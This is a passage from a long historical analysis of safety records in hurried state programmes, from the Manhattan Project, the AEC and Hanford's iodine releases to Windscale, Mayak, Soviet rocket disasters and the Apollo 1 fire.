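| Manhattan District construction | 8.43 | 6.50 | 5.31 |
| Other new military construction by the Corps of Engineers | 14.29 | 10.51 | 7.02 |
| Private construction (Department of Labor) | 26.06 | 27.70 | not available |
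| Manhattan District plants and laboratories | 11.75 | 8.09 | 6.78 |
| Army Ordnance Department | 8.00 | 6.50 | 4.30 |
| Army Chemical Warfare Service | 26.20 | 13.80 | 7.80 |
| Private manufacturing (Department of Labor) | 20.04 | 18.40 | not available |

The builders did well even by this standard. They had 2,358 injuries, 38% fewer than the roughly 3,790 expected at the Corps's usual rates. The Corps's own safety manual applied to both groups, so the rules alone can't explain the gap. The plants and laboratories had 1,446 injuries, more than the roughly 1,050 expected at the rates of the Ordnance Department, which made the Army's weapons and ammunition. But they had fewer deaths than expected, 7 rather than 13.

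Leaving out fixed-price suppliers may also have made the figures look better. The government reimbursed the contractors in the table for their costs, so they lost nothing by spending money on safety. In 1960, builders reimbursed by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had 4.23 injuries per million hours, while its fixed-price builders had 13.35, according to the AEC's *A Summary of Industrial Accidents in USAEC Facilities*. These figures are later and cover different firms, but they suggest that reimbursement was part of the reason for the District's good record.

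Accidents also became less frequent as the pressure grew. Total hours worked tripled between 1943 and 1944, while the injury rate fell from 8.73 to 6.97, and then to 6.05 in early 1945. A deadline alone evidently didn't make these workplaces more dangerous, at least by the measure their managers watched.

### Deaths at Los Alamos

The District's totals leave out accidents at Los Alamos because Groves's office supervised the site directly. At the end of 1944 Los Alamos had about 5% of the project's employees. Wellerstein found an official list of 24 fatal accidents there between early 1943 and September 1946. A rock crushed a bulldozer operator who was building an access road at night. An unreinforced ditch collapsed on a labourer, and a dump truck taking workers to lunch overturned and killed two. Three janitors died after drinking wine mixed with antifreeze. A ten-year-old boy drowned in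 a pond.

Twelve of the deaths fall within the 30 months that the District's table covers, and eight of those appear to have happened at work. If Los Alamos, with 5% of the employees, also had 5% of the hours, its rate was about 0.28 deaths per million hours, two and a half times the District's. That estimate is rough and rests on only eight deaths. Including those deaths would raise the whole project's rate only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12.

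The two best-known deaths came after Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. Six days later, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking blocks of tungsten carbide by hand around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. The blocks reflected neutrons back into the metal, and once enough were in place they set off a runaway chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. Daghlian died of radiation sickness 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was working by hand with the same plutonium core and a beryllium reflector when the core went critical again. The radiation killed Slotin and exposed seven other people. The laboratory suspended such experiments only after this second accident, pending new safety rules.

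By May 1946 the wartime deadline had passed, and everyone at Los Alamos knew the work could kill. The practice continued anyway, which makes it the project's closest example of a risky habit outlasting the emergency. Haste may not have been its only source, since university scientists had also brought a looser style of supervision with them. Another accident that summer fits the same pattern. A 21-year-old scientist, Joshua Schwartz, died and two companions were blinded when a smoke pot they were using to trace air currents exploded. They had instructions to use balloons or other equipment that couldn't burn, and investigators blamed poor supervision by their bosses.

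### DuPont's caution

Groves chose DuPont, which had long experience of making explosives, to build and run Hanford. Its engineers finished the first full-size reactor in only 15 months, but they left wide margins for error. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) describes two separate emergency shutdown systems. In an emergency, 29 boron-tipped rods would drop into the reactor, and if they failed, operators could pour in a boron solution. Boron stops the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The solution would probably have ruined the reactor permanently, and engineers later replaced it with small, removable boron balls.

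DuPont's most famous margin was a set of extra channels for uranium fuel. Physicists in Chicago had designed a reactor with about 1,500 channels, and DuPont's engineers insisted on adding 504 more in case the calculations were wrong. Some of the physicists resented the delay. When the reactor started up in September 1944, its power rose and then sank within hours until it shut down. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms a few hours after uranium atoms split and absorbs neutrons extremely well. After the shutdown, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again, but new xenon then stopped it. Fuel in the spare channels gave the reactor enough extra reactivity to keep running despite the gas. Without those channels, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or design another.

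Those channels protected the schedule more than anyone's health, but the same way of working was also reflected in the injury figures. Between 1943 and June 1945, the staff operating Hanford had about 15 disabling injuries in 12 million hours, or between 1.1 and 1.4 per million. The average for the District's plants and laboratories was 7.79. At the other extreme, a small laboratory in Iowa had a rate of 62 in 1943 and 1944 and 49 in early 1945. Manhattan District noted that the Iowa contractor had no experience preventing industrial accidents and had been slow to adopt the government's programme. Its generous leave policy also made minor injuries more likely to count as lost time, and because it had fewer than 200 employees, the rate rests on few cases.

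Hanford and Iowa were part of the same hastily founded project, with the same general and the same deadline. A contractor's prewar habits therefore seem to have affected accidents more than the project's hasty founding did.

### What the injury figures missed

The 3,879 injuries would not include a worker who inhaled radioactive dust in 1944 and developed cancer in 1960. The safety staff left radiation largely to the District's Medical Section, and the companion volume on medicine, also by Manhattan District (1947), describes a serious effort to control it. Doctors set exposure limits, workers in the reactor programme wore film badges and pocket meters, and supervisors regularly moved people out of the most radioactive areas. The volume concludes that these methods gave workers on the reactors and plutonium "complete protection", but it was too soon to know that. It also admits that the knowledge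 behind the exposure limits was weak, and that plants were using many of the new materials while research into their effects continued.

The Medical Section had limited power to press for more protection. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the section's head, Stafford Warren, thought "normal industrial practices were good enough" for the atomic programme and that special standards should wait for proof of prompt harm. In another article, the museum argues that Groves kept the section subservient to him by setting it up as a separate military programme. He passed over the health group at Chicago, whose relations with Warren soon became strained.

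Officials also worried that workers would learn of the risks to their health. In a reader's comment on Wellerstein's article, Emily Strasser quoted a memorandum of 26 July 1945 about moving exposed workers to other jobs. Its writer considered this vital to the workers' health but feared that it would make others suspicious, and that people who knew their health was at risk would no longer be willing to work.

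The worst abuse grew out of an effort to protect staff. Doctors could not measure the plutonium inside a living worker's body, so they estimated it from the amount in the urine, which required knowing how quickly people excrete it. To measure that rate, doctors working for the project and then for the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947, without telling most of them what it was. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in hospital after a car crash.

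Outside the project's sites, the main hazard came from Hanford's chemical plants, which dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. The process released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Half of it decays every eight days, so letting the fuel sit before processing greatly reduces the release. About 65% of the iodine is left after five days, and less than a millionth after six months. But Groves wanted plutonium quickly, so Hanford's managers processed the first fuel after only a few days. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* gives this short wait as the main reason most of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1947. The managers later extended the wait to about six months.

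Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 in all, with the peak in 1945, according to *About Exposure to I-131*, a page by ATSDR, the US agency that studies toxic substances. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) Hanford's chief health physicist, Herbert Parker, had calculated a safe maximum of one curie a day. *The Early Hanford Reactor Site* (Gnatowski, 2019), an undergraduate thesis based on the main histories of the site, gives an average of more than 500 a day for the first two years. Scientists had planned to dissolve fuel only when the wind would carry the gas away, but the plant's operators also did it in poor winds to keep up deliveries to Los Alamos. By December 1945, vegetation was contaminated in towns nearly 70 miles away.

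Other accounts put less weight on urgency. The *HTDS Guide* from the CDC, the US public health agency, attributes the releases to increased production and a lack of filters. The HEDR Project, which reconstructed the doses that people near Hanford received, estimated that more than 98% of the total dose came from early operations, when the technology for controlling releases was new. Both explanations are partly right, but leaving fuel in a pool of water for longer required no new technology. DuPont did this after Japan surrendered, and the releases fell. This is good evidence that the deadline lowered safety rigour and that lifting it helped.

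The number of people harmed by the iodine is uncertain. The CDC's guide accompanied a study of 3,440 people who had been young children in the area. The study found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses than among those with lower ones. It relied on uncertain estimates of what the participants had eaten and drunk decades earlier, so it can't rule out some harm.

Hanford's solid and liquid waste was a slower problem. DuPont stored the most dangerous liquid in underground steel tanks, but built only enough for one year's output and let most of the other liquid soak into the ground. It also piped cooling water from the reactors back into the Columbia River after holding it for a few hours. Late in 1943 the Army's officer at Hanford ordered water-treatment safeguards for the second reactor but not the first, so that the first could start sooner. When DuPont asked the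 Army what was known about the effects of radiation on the surroundings, the Army put off answering, and the company began its own research on the river. In 2019 the government estimated that the remaining cleanup would cost between $323 billion and $677 billion.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission inherited

The AEC took over the District's plants, many of its contractors and its good injury record. According to Physics Today's *AEC's Safety Record* (1952), the atomic programme had 3.67 injuries per million hours in 1951, while the latest figure for all American industry, from 1950, was 9.30. At Hanford, where General Electric had replaced DuPont in 1946, production workers had one injury in five and a third million hours. By 1960 the rate for the whole programme had fallen to 1.71.

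The Atomic Energy Commission's *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* covers 1943 to 1975. It counts 321 deaths and 19,225 lost-time injuries, a rate of 2.75 per million hours. These figures imply about seven billion hours worked and 0.05 deaths per million hours, less than half the wartime rate. Only six of the deaths had nuclear causes. Daghlian, Slotin and, in 1958, a worker at a Los Alamos plutonium plant died of radiation, and an explosion at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed three men in January 1961.

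The AEC inherited the District's priorities too. In *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the AEC's early years, Hewlett and Duncan write that the wartime programmes had reduced the life sciences to a support function, and that the AEC's first organisation hardly suggested a larger role for them. In October 1948, after radioactive particles had turned up on the ground around Hanford and as far away as Spokane, Parker stopped the plants from dissolving fuel. The AEC allowed the stoppage to last six weeks, then resumed production. So a safety officer could stop the work, but the AEC, which wanted the plutonium, decided for how long.

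A year later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials wanted to learn how to estimate Soviet plutonium output from gases in the air. In December 1949 they had Hanford dissolve fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, and they tracked the plume. Estimates of the iodine released in this experiment, the Green Run, range from 5,500 to 12,000 curies. The public did not learn of it until 1986.

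Production rose again, and so did the radioactivity in the river. According to Gnatowski, Hanford held its cooling water for an average of eight hours before releasing it in 1945, but for only 30 minutes to three hours by 1960. The highest daily release into the river in 1945 was 900 curies. In 1963 the daily average was 14,500, partly because there were more reactors. Most of this radioactivity did people much less harm than the wartime iodine, which accounted for over 90% of the historical dose from Hanford, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. But because the river releases were much higher in the 1960s than during the war, the wartime emergency can't have caused them directly. By then Hanford was producing for the Cold War arms race, and it's impossible to tell from Hanford alone whether its managers were keeping to old habits or responding to new pressure.

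Workers at the weapons plants had an excellent accident record but less protection against harm that developed slowly. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) describes a Senate staff report that focused mainly on 1947 to 1954, when the AEC was expanding production quickly. Senator John Glenn, whose committee produced the report, said the programme had exposed large numbers of workers to potentially dangerous risks and had done "nothing to warn them".

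Even so, neither the District nor the AEC protected the public as well as it protected its workers, partly because of incentives. Accidents in the plant wasted hours of work and delayed the bomb, so preventing them usually helped the schedule too. Letting fuel cool for six months protected people outside the plant but delayed the plutonium. The injury record therefore shows how careful managers were when safety also saved time. The iodine releases are a better test of safety culture because safety and speed conflicted, and in 1945 managers chose speed.

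The AEC later faced a similar conflict in civilian nuclear power. A 1954 law required it both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to decide whether those reactors were safe. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of neglecting safety to help the industry. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own researchers questioned its rules for emergency reactor cooling. Congress voted to abolish the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which started work in January 1975, took over responsibility for civilian reactor safety and had no duty to promote nuclear power.

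The weapons plants stayed outside that arrangement. They passed to a new energy research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. Each agency made the plutonium and also judged the safety of the work itself. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988, and the board could only make recommendations.

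## How did the British and Soviet crash programmes compare?

Britain and the Soviet Union both hurried to make plutonium after the Manhattan Project succeeded, and the Soviet Union later raced the United States into space. The three countries' safety records differ a great deal, so a hurried start did not by itself determine how safe such programmes became.

### Windscale

In 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb. The Ministry of Supply built two reactors, or "piles", at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. They started up in October 1950 and June 1951.

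River water cooled the reactors at Hanford. British engineers worried that a sudden loss of water could send such a reactor out of control, and Britain had few sites remote enough for that risk. They chose air cooling, which was also quicker and cheaper. Fans blew air through a block of graphite, past uranium metal in aluminium cartridges, and out of a tall chimney. This avoided the danger of losing water, but smoke from a fire in the core would also go up the chimney.

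The physicist John Cockcroft recommended filters for that reason. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) reports that the project ignored his advice until late in construction. Builders then had to fit the filters at the top of the finished chimneys, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies".

The graphite was also a hazard. Neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy, that can escape suddenly as heat. After an unexpected temperature rise in 1952, operators began releasing this energy periodically by warming the graphite until the atoms moved back into place.

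In the mid-1950s the government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it. The bomb needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that the piles' designers had never planned to make. Staff loaded the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily, and trimmed the cooling fins on the uranium cartridges to raise output. Managers also allowed more Wigner energy to build up between releases.

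The fire in Pile No. 1 developed over four days in October 1957.

- **7 October:** Operators began a Wigner release by running the reactor at low power with little cooling.
- **8 October:** The graphite seemed to be cooling too early, so they heated it a second time. The official inquiry thought this burst a uranium cartridge, which began to burn. Others have blamed a lithium-magnesium cartridge.
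- **10 October:** Instruments detected radioactivity in the chimney. Operators blew in more air to cool the core, which fed the fire. That afternoon, workers opened a plug in the reactor's face and saw red-hot cartridges. They pushed out the fuel around the fire with poles to make a firebreak.
- **11 October:** Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. Managers then pumped in water, knowing that it might cause a hydrogen explosion, and the fire died down once they also shut off the fans.

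The filters caught much of the radioactive dust but far less of the iodine. An estimated 20,000 to 50,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Hanford released about 15 times the higher figure in total. The highest thyroid dose in a local child was about 0.16 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. Officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres for several weeks. Nobody died at the time. Risk models suggest about 100 later deaths from cancer, but studies of people's health suggest fewer.

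### The inquiry and the inspectorate

The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that had run Windscale since 1954, investigated the accident there itself. An MP asked for an independent committee. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1957), Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had approved a committee under William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design. The other members were the deputy director of the Authority's Harwell laboratory and two professors from its panel of engineering consultants. The committee began work on 17 October and reported nine days later.

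The committee found that operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, that the instruments were inadequate for a Wigner release, and that the staff had no proper manual for one. On 8 November Macmillan promised Parliament the "fullest possible information", but Hansard shows that he published a less technical version of the report. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) summarises a news broadcast that reported, from newly opened files, that Macmillan had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the original would damage confidence in the nuclear industry. He was also trying to persuade Congress to resume nuclear cooperation. The original became public only in January 1988, and a journal reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

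Further inquiries under the industrialist Alexander Fleck criticised the Authority's safety organisation and its shortage of experienced staff. In 1959 Parliament passed a law requiring licences for commercial reactors, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate started work soon afterwards. But the law exempted the Authority's own sites, so the inspectors had no power over Windscale until a separate state-owned company took over the site in 1971.

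### Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet equivalent of Hanford. Prisoners did much of the construction, and the first reactor started in June 1948. In the worst years, around 1950, the average worker in the main plants received close to one sievert a year, about 50 times today's usual limit. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in well over a thousand workers.

Hanford's managers kept their most dangerous liquid waste in tanks, but from 1949 Mayak's managers poured much of theirs into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking and cooking. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of women who had lived along the river, reports a total of 76 million cubic metres of waste containing 2.75 million curies. About 95% of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, or roughly 4,000 curies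 a day.

Comparing releases by total curies can be misleading. At its 1963 rate, Hanford put more curies into the Columbia River in about six months than the Techa received in total. But the Columbia is far larger, and most of what Hanford released decayed quickly. A fifth of the Techa's radioactivity was strontium, which lodges in bone, and one form of it has a half-life of 29 years. Later reconstructions estimated the villagers' average bone marrow dose at roughly a third of a gray, and the highest at two grays or more. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, note that contamination was uneven and fell with distance from the plant, so the averages hide large differences between villages.

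On 29 September 1957, eleven days before operators discovered the fire at Windscale, a waste tank at Mayak exploded. Its cooling system had failed, the waste had dried out, and the remaining salts detonated. About 20 million curies are usually estimated to have escaped from the tank, with a plume carrying some 2 million beyond the site. The authorities moved about 10,000 people, many of them only after a year or more. There is no reliable count of the deaths, and estimates of later cancers range from a few dozen to several hundred.

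Mayak also had seven criticality accidents in its processing plants between 1953 and 1968. All American processing plants together have had seven since the war, and Britain has had one. These figures aren't adjusted for how much material each country handled, but seven accidents at one site suggests that its managers were slow to learn.

### The launch pad, the oxygen chamber and Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union needed the R-16 long-range missile because its first such missile had proved a poor weapon. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, drawing on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, says work was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, then moved the launch to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

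According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the crew fuelled the missile on 23 October and found a leak. A faulty control panel then burst the seals on the wrong fuel line, after which the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days. There was no procedure for draining it, and draining would have ruined it for another launch attempt. The range commander said that his team proposed draining it anyway, but their superiors refused. Technicians therefore repaired the missile while it was fully fuelled.

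The next evening about 250 people were near the pad, and Nedelin was sitting on a chair within 20 metres of the missile. Technicians had left a switch in the wrong position after a test. When someone reset it, with the batteries already on, the second-stage engine fired into the full fuel tank below. Safety rules required unnecessary staff to leave before fuelling, but neither the range commander nor the head of testing felt able to enforce them on Nedelin, their superior. An official list signed within four days gave 74 dead. Sixteen of the injured died later and searchers found two more bodies, which brought that toll to 92. A later state commission counted 78. Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, *Challenge to Apollo*, gives 126, within a reported range of 92 to 165.

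On 23 March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was on the tenth day of an isolation test in a chamber with 50% oxygen at reduced pressure. He cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and tossed it aside. It landed on a hotplate, and his woollen suit caught fire. The doctor on duty took several minutes to open the door, and Bondarenko died that afternoon.

Soyuz 1 came six years later. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes three failed uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft between November 1966 and February 1967. One went off course on re-entry and was lost, one blew up on the pad, and one came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and Soviet leaders wanted a success near May Day. In March 1967 General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste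 had killed the Apollo 1 crew, and that the Soviets were not in such a hurry.

On 14 April engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft awaiting launch, and on 23 April Vladimir Komarov took off in the first. One of its solar panels failed to open, so managers cancelled the second launch and ordered him to land. His main parachute stuck in its container, and the reserve tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled the main one out. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

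Investigators concluded that cabin pressure had squeezed the container and jammed the parachute. Engineers also passed around another explanation, that factory workers had left the containers uncovered during baking, which made the insides sticky. According to The Space Review, either fault would have doomed the second craft too. The solar panel failure therefore probably saved the three men due to fly in it.

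The case for blaming haste is strong but incomplete. Three senior men objected to the launch and were outvoted, but none had thought of the parachute, and four drop tests had missed the problem. Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had caused mistakes. Even so, another uncrewed flight with a normal landing might well have exposed the fault.

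### Secrecy and repeated accidents

| Event | Official account at the time | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Techa discharges, from 1949 | None | About 1990 |
| Mayak tank explosion, 1957 | None | 1989 |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | A simplified report within a month | 1988 |
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Nedelin had died in an air crash | 1989 |
| Bondarenko's death, 1961 | None | 1986 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Twisted parachute lines | 1990s |

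Secrecy made the harm worse at Mayak, since people who don't know that a river is radioactive have little reason to stop using it. It is less clear whether secrecy caused accidents to recur. James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, writes that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader in 1961, later regretted not telling NASA privately about Bondarenko's death in an oxygen fire. The Apollo 1 crew later died in one too, so a warning might have helped. But Oberg considers the secrecy only a marginal excuse for NASA, because its engineers had their own experience with oxygen and thought they could handle it.

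The Soviet government hid the R-16 explosion from the public, but everyone at the test range knew about it, because the range buried 84 of the dead in a mass grave in the workers' town. Even so, another missile killed people there exactly three years later. Secrecy probably did more harm by sparing leaders from outside criticism. The R-16 commission, under Leonid Brezhnev, punished no one, asked for repairs to the pad within 10 to 15 days and planned to resume tests in November.

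Closed inquiries can also reach the wrong conclusion, with no one to challenge it. After a rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk in 1980, killing 48 people, a Soviet commission blamed the launch crew. Engineers found the real cause, an unsuitable material in the fuel filters, only after a similar accident nearly happened the following year. The clearest case is the reactor fault that Soviet engineers discovered in 1983, three years before it contributed to the Chernobyl disaster.

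### What else separated the programmes

Faster construction did not go with greater harm. DuPont finished Hanford's first reactor in 15 months, while Mayak's took about two years and Windscale's about three. Yet Windscale had the reactor fire, and Mayak did the most harm to the people around it. The timing also suggests that the programmes' founding was not the cause. Windscale burned ten years after Britain decided to build a bomb, following changes made to meet a new deadline. Most of the Techa discharges came after the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949.

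The Soviet design bureau that built Soyuz was founded in 1946. In March 1961, with an American astronaut nearly ready to fly, it still flew two complete uncrewed rehearsals before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April. In 1967 it launched Komarov in Soyuz without one fully successful test. The bureau's founding can't explain this difference, since the same organisation made both decisions. The loss of its founder, Sergei Korolev, who died in 1966, doesn't fully explain it either, because he had taken similar risks with an earlier spacecraft, Voskhod.

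A lack of money is a poor explanation for Mayak's safety record, because the Soviet government gave the bomb its highest priority. DuPont's safety experience better explains Hanford's low injury rates. But it did not prevent the iodine releases there, and Windscale's chief builder, Christopher Hinton, had also come from the chemical industry.

Freedom to object probably mattered more than secrecy. Cockcroft got his filters installed despite the mockery, and they reduced the harm. In early 1961 NASA delayed its first astronaut's flight to launch one more empty rocket, as Wernher von Braun, its leading rocket engineer, had advised. Nedelin's officers could not enforce an existing rule. But these are three decisions out of thousands, and the Soviet system combined weak dissent with extreme secrecy, so the accidents can't show how much each contributed.

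Outside inspection can't explain the differences between the three plutonium plants, because none had an outside inspector with the power to stop work in the 1940s or 1950s. All three also began in a race, so their differing records show that haste did not determine how safe a plant would be. But there is no slowly built plant to compare them with, so the records can't show how much safer a calmer start would have made them.

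## Did haste cause the Apollo 1 fire?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The US Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act the following July, and NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with about 8,000 staff and three main laboratories from the older aeronautics agency. The Act listed safer aircraft and spacecraft among the country's aims but did not create a body to oversee safety.

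The Apollo 1 fire happened on 27 January 1967, just over eight years after NASA was founded. NASA was by then working to the deadline President Kennedy had set in May 1961, when he promised to land a man on the Moon before the decade ended. If haste caused the fire, the haste most likely came from production pressure created by that deadline, which was set more than two years after the founding. The founding could still have mattered indirectly, through the habits and safety offices that Apollo inherited from NASA's first years.

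### NASA's first safety offices

Project Mercury, the first American programme of crewed flights, began in a rush. A history on American Spacecraft, a site that reprints NASA's official accounts, reports that in mid-1959 only one of the Mercury team's three main divisions had roughly enough people. Another, led by the engineer Maxime Faget, was "greatly understaffed". An administrator had died of a heart attack that May, and colleagues believed he had overworked himself. The Langley laboratory, which NASA had inherited from its predecessor, supplied some of the missing staff. According to *Management Learns Its Limits*, a chapter on the same programme, more than 325 of Langley's professional staff contributed in the team's first year, and Langley spent about $1.9 million of its own budget on their work.

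The Mercury team grew into the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, where a Flight Safety Office reported to the centre's director. *Apollo Experience Report* (Rice, 1975), NASA's review of its own safety work, says the office had a small staff and only advised the managers of each programme. It was only partly an independent safety authority because it couldn't halt their work.

Rice thought this worked well in Mercury and in Gemini, the two-man programme that followed, because the teams were small and people knew one another. When Apollo moved from design to building hardware, managers added many new staff and reorganised them several times, and test failures took up more and more of everyone's time. The safety office didn't grow enough to keep track of all this and lost touch with the engineers and test crews. This is the clearest case of an early arrangement lasting into a programme it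 no longer suited. But Rice is describing neglect during rapid growth, which could also happen in an agency that began slowly.

At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which launched the rockets, safety staff also reported to the director, Kurt Debus. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from NASA's history of the launch centre, notes that the official reports to Debus in 1966 include nothing written by the safety office. The historians assume that the office's head reported orally at irregular intervals.

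NASA put more visible effort into encouraging people to be careful. Its Manned Flight Awareness programme put up posters of the cartoon dog Snoopy in workplaces. *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979) describes a plan for the first landing crew to carry the names of 300,000 deserving workers to the Moon on microfilm. NASA dropped the plan after the fire.

### The plugs-out test

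NASA planned to launch the first crewed Apollo flight on 21 February 1967. Its commander was Virgil "Gus" Grissom, who had flown in the Mercury and Gemini programs. With him were Edward White, the first American to walk in space, and Roger Chaffee, who had never flown in space. Official reports call the mission Apollo 204, and NASA later named it Apollo 1. The crew would travel in the command module, a cone-shaped cabin built in California by North American Aviation.

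The test on 27 January was a launch rehearsal with the spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. It was called the "plugs-out" test because, near the end of the countdown, technicians would disconnect the cables linking the spacecraft to the ground to check that it could run on its own power. According to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, the crew had asked to practise an emergency escape. Planners added the practice to this test because the next rehearsal would use a fuelled rocket, which they considered hazardous.

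The crew entered the cabin soon after 1 pm. Grissom noticed an odour like sour milk in his oxygen supply, and the countdown stopped for more than an hour while technicians took a sample. Investigators later ruled out any link with the fire. After this delay, technicians closed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), 2 psi above the pressure outside. Communications were so bad that the test conductor at times couldn't understand the crew. At 6:20 pm, ten minutes before the simulated launch, the countdown stopped again while engineers looked for the fault.

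NASA's investigators reconstructed the fire from voice tapes, sensor data and the wreckage.

| Time from the crew's first report of fire | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10 seconds before | Power failed for an instant, probably when an electric arc started the fire |
| 0 (6:31:04 pm) | A crew member reported a fire in the cockpit |
| 7 seconds | Flames spread from their starting point, low on Grissom's left |
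| 12 seconds | A second, garbled message began |
| 15 seconds | The cabin wall burst at a pressure of at least 29 psi |
| 18 seconds | All voice and data signals stopped |
| 20 seconds | The oxygen began to run out and thick smoke formed |
| 25 seconds | The atmosphere in the cabin was lethal |
| About 5 minutes | Rescuers had all three hatches open |
| About 9 minutes | The first firemen arrived |
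| 12 minutes or more | The first doctors arrived |

Some witnesses remembered the fire spreading much more slowly than it did. A technician watching the hatch window on television recalled flames growing for about three minutes. The sensor data, which are more reliable, show that anyone outside had less than half a minute to act before the cabin became lethal.

Technicians near the spacecraft fled when its wall burst, fearing the whole cabin was about to explode. Several soon came back, and six men took turns removing the hatches by touch. They repeatedly had to go out for air because their gas masks were made for toxic fumes, not dense smoke. Doctors treated 27 men for smoke inhalation. The medical panel estimated that the astronauts lost consciousness 15 to 30 seconds after the first spacesuit failed, and that nobody could have revived them after another four minutes. They died from breathing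 toxic gases, with burns as a contributing cause.

### Why the cabin burned so fiercely

The Apollo cabin held oxygen at 16.7 psi. In sea-level air, oxygen contributes about 3.1 psi of the total 14.7, so each cubic foot of the cabin contained 5.4 times as much oxygen as ordinary air.

The missing nitrogen mattered too. A flame spreads by heating nearby material until it gives off vapour, which then burns. In air, the flame also heats nearly four nitrogen molecules for every oxygen molecule, and the nitrogen carries off heat without burning. In pure oxygen, more of the heat reaches the fuel, so the flame is hotter and spreads faster, a weaker spark can start it, and many materials that go out on their own in air keep burning.

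The cabin contained about 70 pounds of flammable material, according to Time (1967). This material included strips of Velcro and the nylon netting that kept small objects from falling into the equipment. The netting carried the flames along the wall and scattered drops of burning nylon.

NASA had thought hard about fire in orbit, where the danger is smaller. In orbit, the cabin would hold oxygen at only 5 psi, about 1.6 times the oxygen pressure of sea-level air. Flames also burn less readily without gravity, because hot gas doesn't rise and draw in fresh oxygen. Astronauts wearing spacesuits could put out a fire by letting the cabin's oxygen escape into space. On the launch pad, opening a valve could only lower the cabin pressure to that of the outside air, leaving 88% of the oxygen inside.

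Designers had also chosen materials for use in orbit. They insulated the wires with Teflon because tests in oxygen at 5 psi showed that an overheated bundle of wires could melt without starting a lasting fire. But at 16.5 psi, sparks from an arc could ignite material several inches away. Teflon was also soft, so rubbing or careless installation could expose the metal underneath.

The crew were trapped because the inner hatch opened inward and the cabin pressure held it shut. The pressure of gas in a sealed space rises in proportion to its absolute temperature, so an average rise from about 20°C to 240°C would be enough to take the cabin from 16.7 to 29 psi. The force on each square foot of the hatch was already 288 pounds before the fire, and it was about 2,000 pounds just before the cabin wall burst. Flames blocked access to a valve for venting the cabin, and the Board calculated that opening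 it would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. Even without the pressure, the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and the crew had never opened it that quickly in practice.

### Why nobody rated the test as hazardous

Under Kennedy Space Center's rules, a test was classed as "hazardous" only if it involved fuelled rockets, certain dangerous propellants, extremely cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosive devices or altitude chambers, which imitate the low pressure of space. The plugs-out test involved none of these. The rules covered the rocket and the test facilities but not the gas around the crew.

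The "hazardous" label was applied inconsistently. In the altitude chamber, technicians had filled the same command module with pure oxygen above sea-level pressure four times, for a total of six and a quarter hours, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. Those tests were labeled hazardous because they took place in a chamber, but the test on the pad was not, even though the cabin and the oxygen conditions were the same.

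If the test had been classified as hazardous, emergency procedures that Kennedy already had would have applied. The Board found that no fire, rescue or medical teams were in attendance. It is less clear that such teams would have saved the crew, because a trained team with proper breathing equipment might only just have opened the hatches before the four-minute limit. A better hatch would have helped more. Robert Van Dolah, the Board's explosives expert, testified that a hatch that opened in two or three seconds could have saved them.

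### What the Review Board found

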